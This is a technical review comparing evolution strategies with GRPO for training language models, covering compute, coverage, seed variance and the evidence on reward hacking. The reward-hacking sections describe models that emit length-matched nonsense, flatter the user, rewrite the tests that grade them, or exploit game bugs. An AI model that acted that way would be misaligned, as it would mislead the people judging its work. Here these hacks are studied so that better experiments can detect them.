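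EGGROLL, the low-rank method, evaluates many population members at once, which gives it an advantage when methods are compared at equal running time. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV-7 model on Countdown, using the same hardware and time for each method, and report 35% accuracy for EGGROLL and 23% for GRPO. The result may not hold for transformers, which can't generate as many answers in parallel.

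Averaged over the same seven models, ESSAM scores 78.27% on GSM8K and GRPO scores 78.34%, which is effectively a tie. Plain ES scores about two points lower. The methods differ much more in memory use. Gu and colleagues cite ESSAM as evidence that ES needs about a tenth of the GPU memory that reinforcement learning does.

Hyper-ES searches for the best mixture of ten short GRPO runs. Its developers report that it beats GRPO with a LoRA adapter by up to a percentage point while using 10% fewer gradient updates. Together, the ten runs process 17,920 training questions, compared with about 20,000 for the GRPO baseline on the Qwen2.5 models. The 10% figure excludes the evolutionary search, which needs another 14,400 answers in every generation.

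### Answers, GPU-hours and memory

GRPO uses more compute per answer than ES. Hoy and colleagues estimate that ES takes 2 operations per weight and token, all in the forward pass, while GRPO takes 8. The GRPO figure includes a pass through a reference model, which GRPO without a KL penalty doesn't need, but leaves out the separate pass that generates the answer. Those two passes take the same amount of compute, so 8 is about right.

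Because of this four-to-one ratio, Ba and colleagues could match computation by giving ES 32 answers per question and GRPO 8. The table uses the same ratio for the other comparisons. The totals for Ba and colleagues assume they used all of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training questions.

| Comparison | ES answers | GRPO answers | ES computation relative to GRPO | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
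| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown | 3 million | 3 million | 0.25 times | ES on all seven models |
| Hoy and colleagues, 100 iterations | 600,000 | 40,000 | 3.7 times | ES on three of four tasks |
| Hoy and colleagues, 300 iterations | 1.8 million | 40,000 | 11 times | ES on all four tasks |
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | 480,000 | 120,000 | equal | GRPO on all three models |

ES wins with a quarter of the computation in the first row but loses with equal computation in the last. The first run uses 15,000 answers per training question, while the last uses 64 for ES and 16 for GRPO. GRPO may learn faster from each answer, while ES keeps improving for longer. However, Abdi and colleagues gave both methods many passes through 200 questions and GRPO usually stayed ahead, which doesn't fit this explanation. Plotting learning curves for ES and a properly tuned GRPO against the number of answers would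 settle the question better than comparing final scores.

ES also takes longer to run than its operation count suggests, because generating an answer token by token is much slower than a training pass with the same number of operations. Suppose answers in the experiments of Hoy and colleagues average 500 tokens, and one GPU generates 10,000 tokens per second and runs training passes at 400 trillion operations per second. GRPO would then need about 34 minutes to generate its answers and 20 minutes to train on them. ES would need about 8 hours for 100 iterations and 25 hours for 300, or roughly 9 and 28 times GRPO's total. These times are for a single GPU, but ES can divide the work among many machines, even if the connections between them are slow.

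ES needs less memory than GRPO, but the size of the gap depends on how GRPO is implemented. For a model with 7 billion weights, full-weight GRPO with Adam needs 112 GB at 16 bytes per weight, plus 14 GB for the frozen reference copy. ES needs 14 GB for the weights. GRPO therefore needs nine times as much memory, close to the tenfold saving reported for ESSAM, although this excludes the memory both methods need for the answers they generate. A LoRA adapter and checkpointing narrow the gap, and in the supervised tests of Panchal and colleagues they brought backpropagation's memory use to within a factor of two of forward-only training. The tenfold saving therefore matters most when all the weights need to be trained.

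### Solving a problem in any of several attempts

The scores so far count one answer per problem, a measure called pass@1. Pass@k instead counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, an evaluator samples n answers to each problem, counts the c correct ones, and averages

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5.

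Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@32. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, its pass@1 and pass@32 are both 50%. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@32 is almost 100%.

Two papers from August 2026 found that ES does better than reinforcement learning at larger values of k. Ba and colleagues trained the first three models below on GSM8K and averaged their scores on six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science and programming as well as mathematics. They trained the fourth, which was already specialized for reasoning, on harder mathematics and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

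| Model | Pass@1: untrained | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: ES | Pass@32: untrained | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO has the highest pass@1 in every row, and ES has the highest pass@32, leading GRPO by 0.9 to 3.4 points. In 15 of the 18 individual comparisons after GSM8K training, GRPO fell below the untrained model at both 16 and 32 attempts, so training made some problems harder to solve by repeated sampling.

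*Beyond the Best Guess*, from the laboratory that developed the ES method of Qiu and colleagues, reports the same pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, it compares ES with reinforcement learning on six Qwen models. ES typically caught up at k = 2, then led by a margin that grew with k. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the untrained model eventually overtook the one trained with reinforcement learning, but not the one trained with ES. On harder mathematics, the paper again uses released checkpoints for comparison, Oat-Zero at 7 billion weights and SimpleRL-Zoo at 14 and 32 billion. ES again led at larger k, but those checkpoints come from different training runs, so the method may not be the only cause.

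Both papers attribute reinforcement learning's weaker coverage to a narrowing of the model's outputs. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 60% of the time, by a rare method 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. A group of eight answers has a 66% chance of containing no example of the rare method. In that case, GRPO raises the probability of the common method at the expense of everything else, including the rare one. Over many updates, the model may lose the rare method altogether, leaving it without that alternative if the common method fails on a related problem. When Ba and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the entropy of its token probabilities (how evenly they are spread) fell substantially under GRPO but changed little under ES.

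Their explanation for ES is that its population contains models that succeed on different problems. If one member solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, the probability that at least one of two answers is correct, taking one from each, is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. For two answers from a single model with the same 50% average success rate, it is 0.75. This argument applies directly to a population, but the user receives only the model at its center. The proof that the advantage carries over to that model assumes that, after the update, its success rates stay close to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the members. The measured gains are consistent with this assumption but don't test it.

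*Beyond the Best Guess* gives the related explanation that ES favors weights whose reward survives small perturbations and doesn't directly raise the probability of particular answers. Greedy decoding may also help. A greedy answer depends on which token is most likely, not on how much more likely it is than the others, so scoring greedy answers does little to reward greater certainty.

ES may preserve coverage simply because it trains the model less. That could fully explain the result on Qwen2.5-7B, where ES lowered pass@1 by 0.5 points and raised pass@32 by 0.1. It doesn't explain the result on Llama-3.2-3B, where ES raised both measures by 1.8 points. A fairer test of coverage would compare ES with GRPO stopped early at the same pass@1, or with a GRPO variant designed to preserve variety, such as one with a looser upper limit on clipping.

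Ba and colleagues also tried combining the two methods, using each for half of the updates. On the reasoning model, ES followed by GRPO reached a pass@1 of 52.3%, close to the best single method, and a pass@32 of 79.2%, slightly better than either method alone. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same order gave a pass@32 of 76.5%, worse than either method alone, so the combination isn't reliably better.

Higher coverage is useful when something can identify the correct answer, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program, and when the benefit justifies the computation needed to generate the extra answers. For a user who takes the first answer, the pass@1 column matters more, and GRPO led in that column at equal computation.

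### Which models the comparisons cover

Direct comparisons between ES and reinforcement learning cover models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families. Above 8 billion parameters, the evidence comes mainly from the released checkpoints. Supervised zeroth-order training has been used on larger models, up to 66 billion parameters with MeZO and 70 billion with Addax, but neither result shows how well ES would optimize a reward at that size.

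As of October 2026, no developer has publicly reported using ES to train a frontier model. Much of the research comes from universities and company labs such as those at Cognizant and Huawei. Frontier developers may have private results, but the published comparisons show no clear reason for them to switch. This is because they have enough memory for backpropagation, and generating answers is one of the main uses of compute in their training.

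## Testing whether evolution strategies resist reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* claims in its impact statement that ES is "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than reinforcement learning. The direct evidence is one experiment, in which the reward depended only on the length of the answer. ES did better than GRPO, but the experiment had few runs and tested a mild kind of hack. The proposed explanations give some reason to expect ES to resist hacks that small changes to the weights destroy, but no reason to expect it to resist hacks that survive such changes, such as flattering the user.

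### A reward for length alone

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers. For each question they wrote down the shortest correct answer s, and they scored the model's answer y by how far its length in characters was from that target:

$$R=-\,|\mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{len}(s)|$$

The only two training prompts asked for 3 + 5, with the target "8", and whether penguins can fly, with the target "No". The test used eight other short questions, such as the capital of France and 15% of 200, with 20 sampled answers to each. The reward does not depend on whether an answer is right, so a model that replied "No" to all eight test questions would miss the target length by about one character on average and get an almost perfect score.

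Qiu and colleagues ran each setting for 1,000 iterations with four seeds. GRPO sampled 30 answers per prompt and ES used a population of 30, and each run generated 60,000 answers. For GRPO, they tried a KL coefficient β of 0 and ten values between 0.01 and 1. For ES, which had no KL penalty, they tried σ values of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015, with α set to half of σ.

GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when β was 0 or 0.01, but higher values of β prevented this. Qiu and colleagues report no such behavior from ES. Their table covers the settings with an average reward above 0.85. A reward of 1 means the output is exactly the target length, and 0 means it is 2,000 characters off. The fourth column below converts the rewards to characters, assuming a linear scale.

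| Method | Setting | Reward | Characters from target | KL from base model | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 | 266 | 0.861 | in some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 258 | 1.354 | in some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 178 | 1.591 | none reported |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 238 | 1.384 | none reported |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 222 | 0.274 | none reported |
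| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 162 | 0.813 | none reported |

ES reached the highest reward, stayed closer to the base model, and varied less between runs. But the averages in the first two rows exclude every model that hacked the reward. This probably explains why GRPO's KL rises from 0.861 to 1.591 as β goes from 0 to 0.0167, even though a stronger KL penalty should keep the model closer to the base model. Hacked models had probably moved furthest from the base model, so excluding them lowers the average most where hacking was most common.

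The exclusion also affects a comparison that Qiu and colleagues rely on. They point out that ES avoided hacking even though its reward was similar to that of GRPO with β at 0 or 0.01. This is true of the GRPO models that did not hack, but the hacked models may have scored higher than any ES model, since nonsense of exactly the right length scores 1. The table therefore can't show whether ES would have avoided hacking at that level of reward.

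### What a few clean runs can rule out

If each run has a probability p of ending in a hack, then n runs all stay clean with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For the four runs at a single ES setting, the limit is 53%. If ES hacked in half of all runs at that setting, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing four clean ones. Pooling all twelve ES runs lowers the limit to 22%, but this assumes that hacking is equally likely at every σ. The four runs at σ = 0.0005 missed the reward cutoff, so they optimized the reward less and had less opportunity to hack it. Excluding them gives a limit of 31%.

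Qiu and colleagues' table marks the two settings where GRPO runs hacked the reward, but not how many runs did. Each setting had four GRPO runs. At least one must have hacked, and at least two were presumably clean, since the table gives a standard deviation for the remaining runs. That leaves between two and four hacked runs out of eight, against none of the eight ES runs. If both methods were equally likely to hack, all the hacked runs would be GRPO runs by chance 23% of the time if there were two, and 4% of the time if there were four. The result leans in favor of ES, but how strongly depends on the number of hacked GRPO runs, which Qiu and colleagues could easily publish.

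The same uncertainty applies to the KL penalty. Hacking disappeared when β rose slightly, from 0.01 to 0.0167. If the true hacking rate at 0.0167 were 30%, four runs would still show no hacking 24% of the time.

The result also depends on what counts as a hack. Qiu and colleagues describe nonsense symbols, and they use KL divergence as a stand-in for question-answering ability instead of reporting the share of correct answers. A fluent wrong answer of the right length, such as "Blue" for the capital of France, would exploit the reward just as much and be easier to miss. The LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, which discusses the September 2025 version of the paper, claims that ES produced a couple of short answers that failed to address the question, though far fewer than GRPO. This contradicts the paper, and the post doesn't quote the answers. Grading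 the sampled answers for correctness would show whether ES produced hacks of this kind.

### How hard the training pushed

Even with the best ES setting, answers differed from the target by an average of 162 characters. The targets in the test average about three characters, so nearly all of that difference is extra text. But the rewards of individual ES answers cluster near 1, so the average probably mixes many very short answers with a few long ones. For example, if 90% of the answers matched the target exactly, the rest would have to be about 1,600 characters too long.

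Whether GRPO hacked the reward also depended on how hard it optimized. With step sizes of 0.000002 and 0.000003, its rewards stayed close to the base model's at every β that Qiu and colleagues tried. Its average reward passed 0.85 only at the largest step size, 0.000005, with β no higher than 0.0464. They note that combining a high step size with a low β often broke the model. ES shows the beginning of a similar pattern. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.0015, and α with it, increased the reward by 0.03 and tripled the KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues did not test a larger σ or a longer run, either of which might have broken the ES models too.

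A more basic limitation is that the hack earned no more reward than an honest answer. To the question "Name one primary color", the answer "Red" and a string of three random symbols both get the maximum reward. The symbols may be easier to reach, but the reward doesn't favor them, so the experiment tests whether a method damages abilities that the reward fails to protect. In the cases that worry people most, hacking earns more reward than honest work, as when a model can't solve a programming problem but can make the tests pass. A method could do well on the length task and still hack whenever hacking earns more reward.

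ES's lower KL divergence doesn't settle this either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, derives an upper bound on how much an evaluator's errors can matter at a given distance from the base model, and shows that distance alone can't rank methods by their vulnerability because the location of the scoring defect also matters. Suppose the base model flatters the user in 30% of its answers and a faulty reward gives flattery higher scores. Training the model to flatter every time requires a KL divergence of only about 1.2 over the whole answer (the negative natural logarithm of 0.3). If the hack is instead a string that the base model would write once in a billion answers, training the model to write it every time requires a KL divergence of about 21. A limit between these two values would prevent the model from writing the string every time but would still allow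 it to flatter in every answer.

### Hacks that small weight changes destroy

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for why ES might lead to less reward hacking. The first is that ES optimizes a smoothed objective, so a hack that works only at one precise setting of the weights gains little.

There is good evidence that ES favors weights whose neighbors also score well. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) compared ES with policy-gradient methods at teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. Networks trained with policy gradients were significantly less robust to random changes in their weights. Qiu and colleagues cite this work to support their claim about reward hacking, but it concerns how well a behavior survives such changes, and a reward-hacking behavior can survive them too.

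ES favors an honest solution over a higher-scoring hack only if perturbations break the hack often enough. Suppose an honest solution and all its perturbed copies score 0.8, while a hack scores 1.0 but copies that lose it score only 0.2. If a share f of the copies keep the hack, their average is f + 0.2(1−f), which exceeds 0.8 once f is above 75%. This threshold falls as the hack's score rises. If the hack scores 100 times as much as the honest solution, it raises the average above 0.8 even when only 2% of the copies carry it out.

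Smoothing can even make reward hacking more likely, because the honest solution may be more sensitive to weight changes than the hack. Solving a long mathematics problem requires many correct steps, and a small change to the weights can spoil any of them. In tests by Wu and colleagues, rounding the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits cut its accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points. Opening every answer with praise is much simpler and may survive far more noise. Suppose the honest solution scores 0.9 at the center but averages 0.6 over its perturbed copies, while flattery scores 0.8 everywhere. ES would favor flattery because it compares the averages, whereas a method that compares only the scores at the center would favor the honest solution.

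Dailey and colleagues found that, late in ES training, almost every perturbed model could score below the parent while the parent kept improving. The model the user receives can therefore earn more reward than its perturbed neighbors, and that extra reward could come from a hack as easily as from skill.

Commenters on the LessWrong post raised similar doubts. One argued that "reward hack" is a human category, so there is no reason for hacks as a group to be more sensitive to weight changes than other solutions. Another suggested that if one member of a population of 1,000 found a hack worth 100 while the others scored 1, ES would move toward the hack. With z-scores and Qiu and colleagues' ratio of α to σ, however, the update would cover only about 1.6% of the distance to that member's weights. The next population uses new noise, and in billions of dimensions it has no realistic chance of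 landing on the same point. If later members keep finding the hack, it must work over a broad region of weights, and smoothing gives little protection against such a hack.

The commenter who doubted that hacks are fragile proposed measuring the reward around models that have already hacked. The GRPO models that Qiu and colleagues excluded would be suitable, and the test would need no training. For each model, a researcher could add noise at several values of σ, score perhaps 30 copies at each value, and record how many still write nonsense. Doing the same with clean models at a similar reward would show whether hacks disappear at lower noise than honest behavior does.

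### Hacks found by sampling tokens

The second explanation concerns how the methods explore. GRPO samples every token at random, so it occasionally produces a very unlikely answer. Suppose a nonsense symbol has a probability of 0.0001 of replacing the usual answer. It would appear about six times among the 60,000 answers in a GRPO run. If one of those answers is much closer to the target length than the other 29 in its group, which all score about the same, its advantage is about 5.4. GRPO then makes the symbol more likely, so later groups contain it more often and the hack can spread.

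In Qiu and colleagues' version of ES, each perturbed model picks its most likely token, so a symbol with a probability of 0.0001 would appear only if a perturbation made it the most likely token. This makes the explanation plausible for the nonsense symbols in the length experiment, which were presumably very unlikely at the start. If the explanation is correct, the protection comes at least partly from greedy decoding and could disappear in an ES run that samples its answers.

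ES offers much less protection from a hack that the model is already close to choosing. If a flattering opening is the second most likely choice, at 40% against 45% for a neutral one, a slight change to the weights is enough to put it first. Some perturbed models will then flatter and others won't, and ES can reinforce flattery from the difference in their rewards. The same applies to a lenient grader, such as one that accepts any answer containing the right number. Many perturbed models might list several candidate numbers, and the grader would reward them if one was right.

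Weight noise might be better than token noise at finding hacks that take several steps. Suppose a model must make five unusual choices in a row to tamper with a test, each with a probability of 10%. If the choices are independent, sampling finds all five once in 100,000 answers. A single perturbation affects all five choices, so it could make them all more likely at once. Qiu and colleagues make a similar argument for ES, that one draw of noise determines a whole answer, and it applies equally to undesirable answers.

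### Bugs that evolutionary search has exploited

Networks trained with ES have hacked rewards before, though they were much smaller than language models. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an ES to train networks to play Atari games. In Qbert, the player scores points by hopping around a pyramid of cubes. One network learned to finish the first level and then hop about until a bug in the game made the cubes blink and the score climb to nearly a million. Another learned to jump off the pyramid and lure an enemy into following. It lost a life each time but scored enough points to earn a new one, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely.

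This ES method also perturbed the weights with Gaussian noise and combined the perturbations that scored best, so searching over perturbed weights does not reliably prevent hacking. The first network triggered the bug in only a minority of its test games, which suggests that ES can favor even an unreliable hack if the reward is high enough. The example doesn't show that ES leads to hacking as often as reinforcement learning, which also has a long record of such cases.

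Other evolutionary algorithms have exploited badly specified goals many times. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected dozens of anecdotes about evolutionary search in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, simulated creatures bred for speed evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. In another, a software-repair algorithm had to fix a sorting program, but the tests checked only whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted.

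The problem persists in newer systems that use a language model to propose changes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and other users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, and reported frequent reward hacking. In one user's experiment, the system created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. AlphaEvolve's developers had added an agent that looks for known loopholes before a search begins. It caught many common ones, but new hacks still often emerged during the search.

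These systems change programs or body plans, which may have no equivalent of a small Gaussian change to every weight, so they are weaker evidence about ES on language models than Qbert is. They do show that selecting among whole candidates by their final score, without gradients or token sampling, leaves ample opportunity for reward hacking.

### ES on learned reward models

A learned reward model is a more realistic test than a length formula. It is trained on human preferences, so it tends to reward fluent text and usually has systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) has the closest independent test. It compared GRPO on a LoRA adapter with an evolutionary search over the adapter's singular values, starting both from the same supervised model.

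In the first experiment, they trained Mistral-7B with ESSA and, separately, with GRPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and safety. ESSA reached a higher reward. They then asked GPT-4o, which they had not used in training, to compare the two models' answers to new prompts. It preferred ESSA's answer in 12% of cases and GRPO's in 12%, and called the rest a tie.

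ESSA's higher reward thus came with no visible improvement in quality. Mild reward hacking could explain this, but so could a reward difference too small for GPT-4o to notice. With 100 prompts, for instance, the difference between the two preference rates would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The result is not evidence that gains in reward reflected gains in quality more reliably under evolutionary search than under GRPO.

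In the second experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, with a different reward model. The table gives measurements from the end of training.

| Measurement | Before | ESSA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 626 | 745 | 722 |
| Entropy of generated text | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Share of distinct word pairs | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| Relative change in the adapter | 0 | 2.40 | 4.23 |

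Writing longer answers is a common way to raise a reward model's score without improving the content. Answers grew 19% longer under ESSA and 15% longer under GRPO, so evolutionary search showed no resistance to that bias. Korotyshova and colleagues consider both increases moderate. Entropy, however, tripled under GRPO and barely changed under ESSA, so GRPO changed the model's output much more. Neither measurement shows whether the answers got better or worse, and the two methods may not have reached the same reward.

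ESSA also only rescales directions learned from supervised examples, while Qiu and colleagues' method applies ES to all the weights. ESSA therefore can't learn a hack that needs a new direction, but it can easily amplify one already present in the examples, such as longer answers. ES on all the weights has far more freedom both to learn new hacks and to amplify existing ones.

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested full-weight ES against GRPO on a learned reward model, a coding task that the model can cheat on, or a reward that favors flattery. Cognizant (2026), whose lab developed the method, wrote in a March post that success in "a few controlled settings" is not enough to make ES a foundation for training language models. The post introduces an expanded paper that adds mathematics and puzzles, but in their ICML poster, Qiu and colleagues still base their claim of "less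 tendency to reward hacking" on the original length experiment.

### A test that could settle the claim

A better experiment would score every answer with both a proxy reward that has a known defect and a separate measure of true performance. Both methods would train only on the proxy. The experiment would also need several kinds of hack, because the two explanations predict different results for each.

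| Hack | Proxy reward | True measure | Prediction from the two explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense of the right length | answer length | share of correct answers | ES hacks less |
| Flattery | a judge that favors agreement | accuracy when the user is wrong | little or no difference |
| Tampering with tests | share of tests passed | hidden tests | depends on how rare and how fragile the tampering is |

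Suitable tasks already exist. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a coding setup in which the model can rewrite the tests that grade it. Models start doing this during reinforcement learning without being prompted, and a program can detect rewritten tests unambiguously. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of simple grid games for language models and tracks safety performance as well as reward. It trains small open models with reinforcement learning, so researchers could add ES runs on the same games.

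Methods should be compared at equal proxy reward, since one that barely optimizes the reward will show little hacking. In image generation, *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6.0, then compared the images on other measures. It also repeated the comparison at different scores, and its own method did well at scores below 7 but began to degrade later in training. Comparing methods at only one level of reward could therefore give a misleading ranking.

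Some rewards may be reachable only by hacking. If a model can score at most 0.8 without hacking and ES stops there, ES may have resisted the hack or may have been unable to optimize further. A control task with the same format but no defect would distinguish the two, because ES should score above 0.8 without hacking if it can optimize further. Researchers should also define each hack before training starts, tune ES and GRPO with equal effort, include GRPO runs with several KL coefficients, and average over all runs, whether or not hacking occurred.

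Two extra variants would help identify the cause of any difference between ES and GRPO. If greedy decoding protects ES, an ES run that samples its answers should hack more. If averaging over nearby weights protects it, adding noise to the weights while GRPO generates answers should make GRPO hack less.

Running enough repeats is quite feasible for tasks with short answers. Showing that ES hacks in fewer than 5% of runs takes 59 runs with no hacks. Detecting a difference between hacking rates of 40% and 10% with 80% probability takes about 32 runs per method. At 60,000 answers each, 59 repeats of the length experiment would generate 3.5 million short answers, not many more than a single Countdown run. Coding tasks would need much more compute per run, so it makes sense to begin with length and flattery.

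## Testing whether results repeat across random seeds

In their conclusion, Qiu and colleagues credit ES with "stable, repeatable improvements across multiple base LLMs". That phrase combines three claims that need different experiments: that runs differing only in their run seed end with similar scores, that the method tolerates changes to its settings, and that it works on many base models. There is fairly good evidence on a few tasks that the final scores of ES runs vary less than those of GRPO runs. There is little evidence that ES tolerates changed settings, because its results depend heavily on σ. ES improved all seven models in the Countdown comparison, but so did GRPO once Qiu and colleagues used a better implementation.

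### Four runs per setting on the length task

The main evidence for the claim about seeds is the experiment that rewarded short answers. Two pairs of settings reached nearly the same average reward, shown here with standard deviations over four run seeds.

| Settings | ES reward | GRPO reward | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.001, β = 0.0464 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 15.5 |
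| σ = 0.0015, β = 0.0167 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 4.8 |

Qiu and colleagues quote the 15.5, but the lower row is the harder test for ES. The variance ratio there is (0.038/0.008)², or about 23. If both methods had the same true spread and the rewards were normally distributed, the larger variance would be more than 15.4 times the smaller only 5% of the time. The difference in spread is therefore probably real (p is about 0.03), but its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the true ratio of standard deviations runs from 1.2 to 19.

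This test works poorly when the data aren't normally distributed, and these data may not be. A standard deviation of 0.038 corresponds to 76 characters. The test set had only eight prompts, so if one run gave answers 600 characters longer to a single prompt, its average would rise by 75 characters. Most of GRPO's spread could come from unusually long or short answers to one or two prompts in one run. Publishing the four rewards separately would show whether this happened.

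The comparison also depends on the settings, because GRPO used a learning rate that often breaks the model when β is low, while ES used settings that caused no visible trouble. On the other hand, leaving out the GRPO runs that hacked the reward probably makes GRPO look more consistent than it was. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Three seeds on four tasks

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence, with three seeds per method. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, before training and right after training on each task.

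| Task | ES, untrained | ES, trained | GRPO, untrained | GRPO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.11 | 4.86 |
| MATH | 0.35 | 0.42 | 4.01 | 5.89 |
| Chemistry questions | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.68 | 7.34 |
| BoolQ | 0.23 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

ES varied less than GRPO across seeds on every task. But the standard deviations in the untrained columns should be close to zero, since every run starts from the same model and the evaluation uses greedy decoding. Even if each seed had drawn a different set of 500 MATH questions, the standard deviation would be only about 2.1 points, half of what GRPO's untrained column shows. Something else in the evaluation must have differed between the GRPO seeds, and it probably added to the spread after training too.

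This could explain all of GRPO's spread on BoolQ, but it explains very little on the chemistry questions, because the standard deviation there rose from 0.68 to 7.34 during training. On Countdown, subtracting the untrained variance from the trained variance leaves GRPO with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, still more than six times that of ES. The experiment supports the claim that ES is more consistent, but less strongly than the trained columns suggest.

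ES's consistency on Countdown also did not last. After the model had trained on the other three tasks, the standard deviation of its Countdown accuracy was 8.78 points with ES and 3.77 with GRPO.

### What paired seeds reveal

Kaya and Hashemi compared only versions of ES, but they used five seeds per setting and reported the spreads. EGGROLL's accuracy on GSM8K had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.0 points on four models, which fits the small ES spreads above.

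Results varied much more for a smaller model on a harder task. In a separate study with three seeds, Qwen3-0.6B finished Countdown training with an average reward of 0.195 and a standard error of 0.047. Multiplying the standard error by √3 gives a standard deviation of about 0.08, or 8 points on a 100-point scale. Some papers print the standard error after the ± sign and others print the standard deviation, so readers have to check which one is used before comparing results.

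In the same study, Kaya and Hashemi ran rank-one and rank-eight perturbations with matching seeds and the same batches of questions. Results at each rank had a standard deviation of about 8 points across seeds. If the runs had been independent, the difference between the ranks would have had a standard deviation of about 12 points, but the published interval implies only about 2. Runs that shared a seed did well or badly together even though the two ranks use different noise, so most of the variation probably came from the questions in the batches. The length experiment lacked this source of variation because every update used the same two prompts.

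Pairing also makes comparisons between methods much more precise. Kaya and Hashemi compared LOO-ROLL and EGGROLL by subtracting one score from the other within each seed and testing whether the average difference was zero. On MATH-500 with the 14-billion-weight model, LOO-ROLL led by 8.08 points at equal running time, and the five differences had a standard deviation of 1.23. The standard error is 1.23/√5 = 0.55, which gives a 95% interval of 6.6 to 9.6 points, so five seeds were plenty to detect the lead. On Countdown with Qwen3-0.6B, the average difference was −0.62 points with a standard deviation of 3.46. The 95% interval runs from −4.9 to 3.7, so five seeds were too few to tell which method was better.

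Fourteen such tests at the 5% level have a 51% chance of producing at least one false positive if there are no real differences and the tests are independent. Kaya and Hashemi used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 14, the next smallest by 13, and so on. LOO-ROLL's gain on Countdown with Qwen3-1.7B had the eleventh-smallest p-value, 0.022, so the correction multiplied it by 4, raising it to 0.089, and the gain was no longer significant.

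### Why ES runs might agree

In the length experiment, the perturbations were the only source of randomness in ES training, because the prompts were fixed and greedy decoding made each perturbed model's answers deterministic. GRPO sampled every token, so a rare token that earns a high reward may turn up in some runs and not in others. For example, a symbol with a 0.00001 probability of appearing in any given answer would appear at least once in about 45% of runs that generate 60,000 answers.

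Z-scoring may also help. It gives every ES update nearly the same length, so one unusual score can't cause an unusually large step.

Two ES runs can finish at very different weights and still lose almost the same amount of reward, even though the random part of an ES update is far longer than the useful part. The noise is spread over many directions, and in the quadratic model of the reward, each curved direction adds its own random loss. The standard deviation of the total loss is as large as its average with two equally curved directions, but only a tenth of the average with 200.

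Smaller populations make each update noisier, which increases both the average loss and its spread. Abdi and colleagues warn that ES has high variance and say that a population larger than the 30 they used would make their results more stable. This caution is reasonable, but their accuracy table gives no spread across seeds to support it.

A small population can also leave the start of training to chance when answers are only right or wrong. Cho and Han propose a check that takes place before training. It draws 200 antithetic pairs at the intended σ, scores them on a fixed batch of questions, and estimates the probability q that a pair ties. The number of pairs needed for a 95% chance that at least one doesn't tie is

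$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\log 0.05}{\log q}\right\rceil$$

If 90% of pairs tie, N is 29. With 16 questions, the check takes 6,400 evaluations, about as many as a few training updates. Cho and Han argue that a smaller population will fail with any optimizer or step size. Even if it eventually succeeds, the time until the first useful updates would depend on the seed.

Shaded bands on training plots can be mistaken for variation across seeds. In Ba and colleagues' GSM8K plots for populations of 8 to 64, the bands show how much the reward fluctuates from update to update within a run. They don't measure differences between seeds, so they can't show whether the late decline at N = 8 would happen again with a second seed.

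### One setting for every model

Qiu and colleagues ran evolution strategies with the same N, σ and α on all seven Countdown models. For their original PPO and GRPO baselines, they chose the best of four combinations of KL coefficient and learning rate for each model. They conclude that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to its settings than evolution strategies are.

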